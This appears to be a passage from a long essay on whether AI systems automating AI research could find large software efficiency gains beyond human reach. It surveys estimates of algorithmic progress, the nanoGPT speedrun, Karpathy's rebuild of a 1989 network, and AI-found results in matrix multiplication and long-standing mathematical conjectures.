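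Another reader thought the cut from 14 to 10 was unjustified, because very large gains do happen: engineers lowered the cost of transistors by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson and Houlden had argued for caution because the biggest well-measured gain in training efficiency was only about two orders of magnitude. The reader replied that this gain was a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, whereas their range concerned greater ability from a fixed amount of compute. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument and reran the forecast with 16 instead of 10. The most extreme outcomes became noticeably more likely, while the chance of a moderate acceleration hardly changed.

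Data is a more serious problem for the high end, since three of the seven factors depend on having more or better data. Much past progress came from using text that already existed on the internet, and AI researchers cannot find another source of comparable size. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He expected AI systems to make their own training material, perhaps aimed more precisely at the skills they lacked, but the paper does not model how.

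The 2026 figures for training compute affect the other part of the estimate, which is how much compute a system able to do all AI research would need. If it needed 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^28, it would use about three orders of magnitude more compute than human learning instead of four, leaving less to gain after full automation. The comparison with the brain gives some support for a gap of a few orders of magnitude. Anything beyond that rests on guesses that could be far too low or far too high.

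### Parts with low ceilings

Some components of AI software have little room left for improvement. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, a perfect one could at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and contrasts it with algorithms whose efficiency has already risen by orders of magnitude and may keep rising.

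Even a component with unlimited room stops mattering once another accounts for most of the cost. Suppose that training needs two processes, with efficiencies A1 and A2, and that their computing costs add up. Overall efficiency A is then:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If both efficiencies start at 1, A is 0.5. The table shows what happens when AI improves only the process with efficiency A2.

| A2 | Overall efficiency A | Total gain | Improved process's share of remaining cost |
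|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 times | 50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.8 times | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 times | 1% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.0 times | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement in one part almost doubles overall efficiency, but the next adds only 9%. If AI then doubles A1, the part that has become the bottleneck, overall efficiency nearly doubles again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. In their view, AI speeds up progress on the parts it is good at, but progress stalls unless it can also improve the bottleneck. They expect the early gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference faster.

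Davidson and Houlden's method multiplies gains together, which is correct when each gain applies to the whole process. For example, halving both the number of training steps and the compute used per step cuts total compute to a quarter. But if two gains apply to separate parts of the process whose compute adds up, multiplying them overstates how much improvement is left.

### Proved limits and assumed ones

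Mathematicians have proved that certain tasks take a minimum amount of work. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a textbook method, needs at most 19 million, so no researcher, however capable, could reduce the number of comparisons by more than about 3%.

Many other limits in computer science depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the main ones turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each with three terms. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed grows exponentially with n. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’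 Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the exponent to about a quarter of n for a million variables, but the worst cases are still far too hard for any computer to solve.

Most of the limits that depended on the hypothesis needed only slight weakening. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of them still hold under an older assumption, from 1990, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The practical limit can therefore stay almost the same even when an assumption behind it turns out to be false.

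OpenAI's algorithm also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis, which researchers had used to derive limits on how fast everyday problems can be solved. One such problem is computing edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text into another. The usual method takes four times as long when the strings double in length, and the stronger hypothesis implied that no method could do substantially better. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new assumption that would restore this limit.

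A similar limit applied to attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. The computation it requires also quadruples when the text doubles in length. Josh Alman and Zhao Song had shown in 2023 that, under the stronger hypothesis, no method could compute attention much faster with extreme accuracy in certain conditions. That hypothesis no longer supports their result, but this does not by itself provide a faster method. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) explains that the result also did not rule out a fast method with moderate error. None of these results sets a minimum on the computation needed to train a capable model, because a developer doesn't need exact answers to the hardest possible cases and can replace a slow operation with a different one.

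### Whether a better researcher would find the improvements

Suppose the limits of software are ten orders of magnitude away, which is about 33 doublings. Each doubling might be only slightly harder to find than the one before, in which case a researcher a little better than the best human would soon find several. Or there might be two easy doublings, followed by many that only a vastly more able researcher could find. The distance to the limits is the same in both cases. In the apple-picking model, that distance corresponds to all the fruit on the tree, while the effect of passing human level depends on how much fruit hangs just above human reach.

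The brain leaves the same question open. It shows that a system can learn well from little data, but evolution took an immense time to find its design by trial and error, and researchers who have studied working brains for generations still cannot reproduce how they learn. A method that suits neurons may also run badly on chips. Davidson and Houlden point out that evolution developed the brain's algorithm and physical structure together, whereas AI researchers working on software alone would have to use the chips they already had.

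The faster algorithm for 3SAT existed throughout the 27 years in which computer scientists assumed there was none. If they had learned in 1999 that they were wrong, they still would not have known whether finding the algorithm would take a slightly better researcher or a far better one.

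## What the history of AI software shows

If large software improvements were just beyond the ability of the best researchers, an unusually gifted researcher or group should occasionally have found one years before anyone else could. The history of AI software contains no clear case of this. Researchers have made one enormous improvement, the transformer, and a long series of small ones. Some of their best ideas were of little use until computers became faster, and a few that needed little computing power went untried for years.

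### How fast efficiency has risen

The usual historical estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is roughly equivalent to Epoch AI's doubling time of about 8 months. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI obtained it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the gain compounds to about 22,000 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, which matches the uncertainty in the Epoch AI estimate.

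This figure covers pre-training only, and estimates that include more of the training process are mostly higher. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated progress at about 3.5-fold a year from the relation between a model's training compute and the length of the tasks it can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results for different model families range from no gain to fiftyfold. By February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

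The highest estimates measure something slightly different, the fall in compute needed to catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the models that used the least compute to match levels of ability others had already reached. A developer can do this by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, and such calculations usually leave out the compute that went into the larger one. Success with distillation therefore doesn't show that anyone could have reached those levels first with so little compute.

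All these estimates rely on limited data, because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers with better methods may also choose to spend more on compute, and the data don't fully record those methods. A statistical fit can then attribute gains to compute that came from better methods, or the reverse. Ho calls this potentially devastating for his threefold figure, since the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

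Ho also finds his higher estimate hard to reconcile with the changes researchers made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

### One large improvement and many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They first ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time (such as the optimizer) with its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

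The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but they measured only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total for small models to about 76-fold, which would still leave a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

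They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a modest loss, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times less. Loss tends to fall as a power of training compute C, once the part that no model can remove has been subtracted. If it falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b greater than a, then:

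efficiency gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 0.7, the gain is proportional to C^0.3 and doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. A new design that is 10 times as efficient at 10^17 FLOP would be 320 times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP, even if nobody discovered anything in between.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023:

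| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Corrected ratio of data to model size | 3.7 |
| All the other changes | 2.6 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected ratio account for 88% of the total. The total works out to 2.1-fold growth a year, and Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times as large.

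The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison. If a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more and more compute and changes nothing else, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress. Much of the threefold annual gain may have come from applying more compute to one 2017 discovery, the transformer, so the figure is a poor guide to how often researchers find something new.

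The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curve has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023 and leave out post-training. Ho and a colleague have estimated that training models to reason at length improved them about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have.

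A separate group reached a similar conclusion by classifying past advances in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI. Josephson calls an advance compute-independent if it already helps in small models and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute. His group tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent ones (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Estimates of the gain from the transformer, which he classes as compute-dependent, range from 10-fold to 50-fold.

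Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, shows how easy it is to overlook a compute-dependent advance. Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little. It later became important in large models. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. But nearly all the ones his group found were the transformer and designs derived from it, so the 99% comes largely from a single breakthrough.

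Better data is the main rival explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han paired a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public dataset from each year. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The two together raised it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all. Patel and Han expected data quality to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

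Most of the later datasets were filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that was already large in 2019. Researchers could have done much of this filtering years earlier, though some later filters were trained on labels from stronger language models that nobody had in 2019. Better filtering is therefore one of the clearest examples of a valuable improvement that people could have made sooner.

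### The speedrun as a public record

The nanoGPT speedrun shows human discoveries one by one. Every entry runs on eight H100 chips, so faster hardware cannot explain the gains. Cunningham and Shetty count 77 records between May 2024 and April 2026 that cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early ones. The table shows six of the most important.

| Change | Minutes before and after | Time saved | Origin |
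|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 30% | Known techniques |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 21% | New research |
| New activation function, normalisation and starting values | 22.3 to 15.2 | 32% | Known techniques, combined |
| Extra shortcuts between layers, limits on output values | 10.8 to 8.2 | 24% | Adapted from recent work |
| U-Net connections, doubled learning rate | 7.8 to 7.2 | 8% | Computer vision, 2015 |
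| FlexAttention with a longer text window | 7.2 to 5.03 | 30% | Imported software |

No single change halved the time, and most of the large savings came from techniques that had already been published. Even Muon grew out of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and a way of approximating matrices that Günther Schulz published in 1933. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out how to combine them in a 2024 draft, when both had been available for six years. Jordan's group then found the best settings by trial and error in a different speedrun, on small images.

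Together, the small changes cut the text needed for training 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens in the original run to 0.73 billion in the record run by early 2025. Faster code alone cannot explain that saving. Evidently, people had not yet found, or at least not combined, many improvements that were well within human reach. This weakens the premise that researchers had already found most of the improvements they could, at least for small models before the contest began.

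Later gains were much harder to find. The first 20 improvements took eight months and made training 15 times faster, so each cut the remaining time by about 13% on average. The next 56 took over a year and only about doubled the speed, so each cut the remaining time by little more than 1%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks one stretch of 2025 into sixteen changes, and the largest saved about four seconds. AI systems have contributed some of the recent records, including one of 77 seconds that Wang (2026) reported in June.

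Gains on such a small model carry over only partly to larger ones. By 18 October 2024, contestants had cut the training time from the original 45 minutes to about 12, a factor of nearly four. When Jordan scaled that version up to 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size, it cost $233 instead of $576 to match GPT-2 on a benchmark, a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because the first factor is for time to a given loss and the second is for cost.

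### Ideas that waited for faster computers

Some ideas came decades before anyone could use them well. Back-propagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each parameter in a neural network, was in use in the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. The network checked every part of an image for the same small patterns. It had about 1,000 artificial neurons and took three days to train on a workstation. Neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990 machines before they made impressive progress on hard problems.

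The breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012 with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics chips. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the annual ImageNet contest, where every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this was worth three to six years of progress at the previous rate, depending on the measure of error. The estimate is weak because the previous rate comes from only two years of contests, but even six years is far less than decades of progress.

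The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that LeCun in 1989 would have found AlexNet's design and training method extremely recognisable. Karpathy was inclined to credit the advance to the thousands of engineers who had improved computers and software since 1989. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise describes the history of neural networks as "inextricable from hardware".

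These cases limit what we can learn about foresight from the historical record. A brilliant researcher in 1990 could have designed AlexNet but would not have been able to show that it worked. If the value of large improvements becomes clear only with a lot of compute, people who discover them early produce an obscure paper and no jump in performance.

### Cheap improvements that nobody used

Residual connections are a stronger example of an improvement that humans overlooked. They add a layer's input to its output, which lets information skip layers and makes very deep networks trainable. The addition takes almost no extra computation. LSTMs had used a similar principle since 1997 to carry information from one step in a sequence to the next, but researchers didn't apply it to networks with hundreds of layers until 2015. A residual network won the ImageNet contest that December.

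The connections matter mainly in very deep networks, and few people could train large ones before about 2012. Researchers found the method about three years after it became useful, so neglect probably explains only a small part of the eighteen-year delay.

Researchers took even less time to correct the ratio of data to model size. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any additional compute for a larger model and relatively little for more text. OpenAI accordingly trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model and data should grow in equal proportion, which led to the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers later traced the 2020 mistake to small test models, incomplete parameter counts, and an unsuitable training schedule.

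Correcting the mistake only required splitting the same budget differently, without inventing anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two likely reasons for the delay. The mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and revealing it took many expensive runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the old and new rules are about equally efficient at the scale Kaplan's group had tested, but that the difference grows above that scale. People therefore found the mistake within about two years of when it became costly.

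A method for spotting such errors was much older. AI researchers used to compare designs on small samples of data and assume the best one would also be best on the full set. In 1993 a group proposed predicting the error on a large dataset by fitting a power law to the results of small tests. The same kind of curve became central to language models only around 2020.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

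In 2022 Karpathy directly tested how much earlier researchers had missed by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network and seeing how far 33 years of later knowledge could improve it. The original had misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's copy misread 82, partly because the original dataset was lost and he reconstructed it from a similar one. He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping the same 7,291 training images.

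| Version | Passes over the training images | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function and optimizer | 23 | 72 |
| Also slightly shifted copies of the images | 60 | 43 |
| Also dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training to stop it from memorising the examples. Together, the changes removed about 60% of the errors without more data and without making the finished network slower to run. Only 10 of the 50 corrected errors came without more training compute. The other 40 needed nearly four times as much training, though extra training alone had not helped the original network. Also training on about seven times as many images brought the errors down to 24.

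The full set of changes would have raised the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, which LeCun's group could have managed. The hardware of the day could therefore have run useful improvements that the best specialists did not find. Dropout, for example, came more than twenty years later. A researcher in 1989 with better judgement might have found some of these techniques much sooner.

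But their total effect was modest, and Karpathy soon ran out of ideas. Many of the best-known later inventions, including residual connections, help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that further progress would have needed a bigger computer. His test could not include improvements that nobody has discovered yet. He also tried only a handful of techniques on a small problem, and he knew in advance which ones had worked elsewhere.

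### Whether people find most of what their computers allow

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this history to compare two views. The first is that AI researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, apart from occasional changes of approach. The second is that many improvements always remain undiscovered, which together are worth orders of magnitude and take thousands of person-years to find. The post favours the first view. It estimates that better learning algorithms have brought at most about a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the corrected data ratio.

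The post checks this against nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a model that matches GPT-2. Training costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The post attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), learning algorithms (5), code better suited to the chips (2.5) and data (8). The split is a guess, and its last three factors multiply to a 100-fold gain from software in seven years. Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with a 700-fold reduction in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss over the same period, so the estimates differ by a factor of seven even for this one small model.

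The small gain from learning algorithms is consistent with people being close to the best that is possible, but also with their having reached the limit of their own ability while much more is possible. The speedrun and the 1989 network both suggest that people can miss sizeable savings when they have no strong reason to look for them.

### How much the absence of a leap should count

A leap far ahead of the field would have to save a factor of ten or more when discovered and take rivals many years to find independently. AlexNet does not qualify because a group in Switzerland had already won image contests in 2011 with similar networks on graphics chips. Training models to reason at length was also a large advance, but DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

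The transformer comes closest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training about 77 times more compute-efficient at 2017 compute levels, though other published estimates for that scale range from 20 to 60 times. But its inventors built on attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, all published within the previous three years or so. Others could plausibly have combined them soon afterwards, but we can't know whether that would have taken two years or ten.

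The best few researchers in each generation offer a partial test of whether large improvements are common just beyond what other leading researchers can find. They can presumably find things the others cannot, so if such improvements were common, they should have found some long before anyone else. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, argues that his own group in Munich published many of the ideas behind modern AI within twelve months in 1990 and 1991. He is an interested party, and other researchers dispute some of his claims. Even if he is right, the ideas brought no leap in performance at the time because computers were too slow, so his group's great foresight would not show up in a record of measured performance.

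Secrecy may also hide some discoveries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that every leading company regularly discovers ways to reduce the compute it needs, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2 and a few by about 10. Companies no longer publish most of these. A company would struggle to conceal a lead of many years, because its models would be far better than its rivals', but a smaller lead could easily go unnoticed.

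A simple calculation with Bayes' rule shows how far the absence of a leap should change someone's mind. Suppose that a person starts with three equally likely possibilities. Large improvements might be common just above the best human level, they might exist only far above it, or there might be hardly any. If they were common just above it, exceptional people would probably have reached one by now, so the person puts the chance of finding no leap on record at only 20%. For either of the other possibilities, the chance is 95%. The rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing no leap, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

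(1/3 × 0.20) ÷ (1/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.95) = 0.095

| Where the large improvements are | Before | Chance of no leap on record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the best human level | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Only far above it | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| Hardly any exist | 33% | 95% | 45% |

The absence is strong evidence against large improvements just above human level, and lowers their probability from 33% to 10%. But the probability that large improvements exist beyond human reach at all falls only from 67% to 55%. The record also does not favor "hardly any exist" over "only far above". No mind far above the human best has ever worked on AI software, so history would look the same in both cases. Another thirty years of research by people of ordinary human ability would not change that.

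The 20% is the weakest number in the calculation. If leaps show up only with enormous compute, or if companies can hide them, a record without leaps is less surprising. Raising the figure to 50% would raise the probability that large improvements lie just above human level from 10% to 21%.

The conclusion drawn from the whole history can also reverse depending on how one classifies a single discovery, the transformer in 2017. Someone who thinks the field would otherwise have needed another decade to find it should count it as a leap. With the original numbers, the chance of seeing at least one leap is 80% if large improvements are common just above human level, and 5% if they aren't. Counting the transformer as a leap would therefore raise the probability that they are common there to 89%.

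## What AI has found in mathematics and algorithms after humans searched for decades

Mathematics and algorithm design allow a more direct test than the history of AI software, because AI systems have worked there on problems that specialists had studied for decades, and other people can check the answers. Since 2025 these systems have found a good deal that the specialists had missed, including small improvements on old records.

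### Faster ways to multiply matrices

Most of the computation in language models is matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 7, though it uses more additions. Since a 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, using his method to multiply the matrices of blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

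Google DeepMind first approached such problems with specialised systems. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for ways to multiply matrices as a game and reduced the 4×4 case to 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1. AlphaDev (2023) shortened the machine instructions for sorting a few items, and programmers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. People could still compete with these systems. AlphaTensor also set a record for 5×5 matrices, but according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026), Kauers and Moosbauer beat it with a search method they designed.

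The company's later system, AlphaEvolve, can work on any problem for which a program can score the answers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a scoring program.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs that scored well and puts them into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code.
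4. The scoring program runs each new version, first on easy tests and then on harder ones, and AlphaEvolve stores the results for the next round.

AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply 4×4 matrices by improving a standard program that looks for multiplication schemes through gradual numerical adjustment. It made 15 successive changes to the program, including adding random noise and a penalty for values far from a whole or half number. The improved program found a scheme that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check the scheme by expanding the 48 products.

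Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2%, but the saving compounds when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. A 4,096×4,096 matrix allows six rounds of splitting, and (48/49)^6 is 0.88, so the whole calculation takes 12% fewer multiplications. It may not run any faster on real chips, because AI-found schemes often contain fractions or complex numbers that slow the hardware down, as *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) notes. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removes the complex numbers by rewriting the scheme in different coordinates. It also cites an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve's scheme may not have been the only one to use fewer than 49 multiplications.

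In October 2026, an OpenAI model made a far bigger advance, in matrix multiplication. Computer scientists use an exponent to describe how the work of multiplying very large matrices grows with their width. In the textbook method the exponent is 3, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 2^3, or 8. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81. Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1990, and 36 years of refinements brought it down only to 2.3712. The model proved that 2.25 is possible, a reduction almost thirty times as large as the reduction over those 36 years.

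*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) rebuilt the result as an explicit algorithm using elementary algebra. Pass generalised a trick from OpenAI's proof to obtain c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications. The trick combines the inputs so that the unwanted terms cancel, which leaves a gap in the output where one more product fits. Specialists had missed this for decades, but one of them simplified it within weeks. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its fixed overhead is too large for practical use. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that AI tools will not suddenly run faster because of this work.

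On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25, so no researcher, however able, could lower it further. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes a long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes barely longer than writing down their entries. Proof-checking software has confirmed part of the argument. The 111-page paper also contained a result about the size of logic circuits that computer scientists had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and the outside researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

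### Conjectures that had resisted for generations

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+e) for every fixed e above zero. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians wrote many papers on the problem over the next 80 years but made little progress.

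In May 2026 a new general-purpose model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, which extend the whole numbers with the square root of −1. The model used more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce more unit distances. OpenAI (2026) says that number theorists knew the necessary tools well, but that their use in plane geometry came as a great surprise. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem.

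The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, the map has an inverse, so it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable:

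F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this with a page of arithmetic, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software.

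Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that have to be zero for the determinant to be constant. Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so he thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians later explained the map using the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different roots factors into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

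The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for 41.6% of them. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the whole hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt raised the figure to 67.2%. On 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude, Alpöge published a full proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments.

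It is not yet clear whether the full proof contains fundamentally new ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had already toyed with, while the full proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of the full proof was new theory and how much existing technique.

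The cryptographic discoveries are harder to judge. In late July, Anthropic reported weaknesses that Claude had found using $100,000 worth of tokens. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt that told the model not to look for "low hanging fruit". In December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported further weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the details, so outsiders cannot tell how long experts had overlooked these weaknesses or whether the methods were new.

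### Beyond human reach, or only overlooked

The three conjectures had not stayed unresolved through neglect. Noga Alon, a leading specialist, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. These results are good evidence that, at least in mathematics, large discoveries can remain after the best people have searched for a long time.

These discoveries do not prove that people could never have made them. The unit distance proof required knowledge of two distant fields, and since most geometers believed the conjecture, probably few of them spent years looking for a counterexample. Keating suggested that the people who had toyed with the ideas behind the quasi-Riemann proof may have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. Only the last is clearly a limit on human ability, and a bolder or more widely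 read group might have overcome the other two.

An AI system that excelled only at combining known ideas could still be valuable in AI research. Many of the large reductions in training time in the nanoGPT speedrun came from existing techniques. Such a system might find many more such reductions, though people could have found most of them too.

Compared with the conjectures, AlphaEvolve's mathematical records are weaker evidence that AI can go further than human experts. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the records, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of them in a few months (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work on dozens of problems across several areas. It also needed a lot of help from experts, who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions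 (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

It can also be hard to separate an AI system's contribution from earlier human work. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine traces part of the solution back to Thomas Hou and Guo Luo's 2013 computer simulation of a fluid in a cylinder. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians circulated rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

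### How often the searches fail

Willison notes that OpenAI said each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000, but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The number of attempts is public for only a few searches.

| Search | Problems tried | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first set | More than 50 | Beating the best known construction | About 20% |
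| AlphaEvolve, later set | 67 | Beating the best known construction | 34% |
| OpenAI's agents, autumn 2026 | 4,000 | Solving an open problem | At least 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Solving an open problem with a computer-checked proof | 3% |

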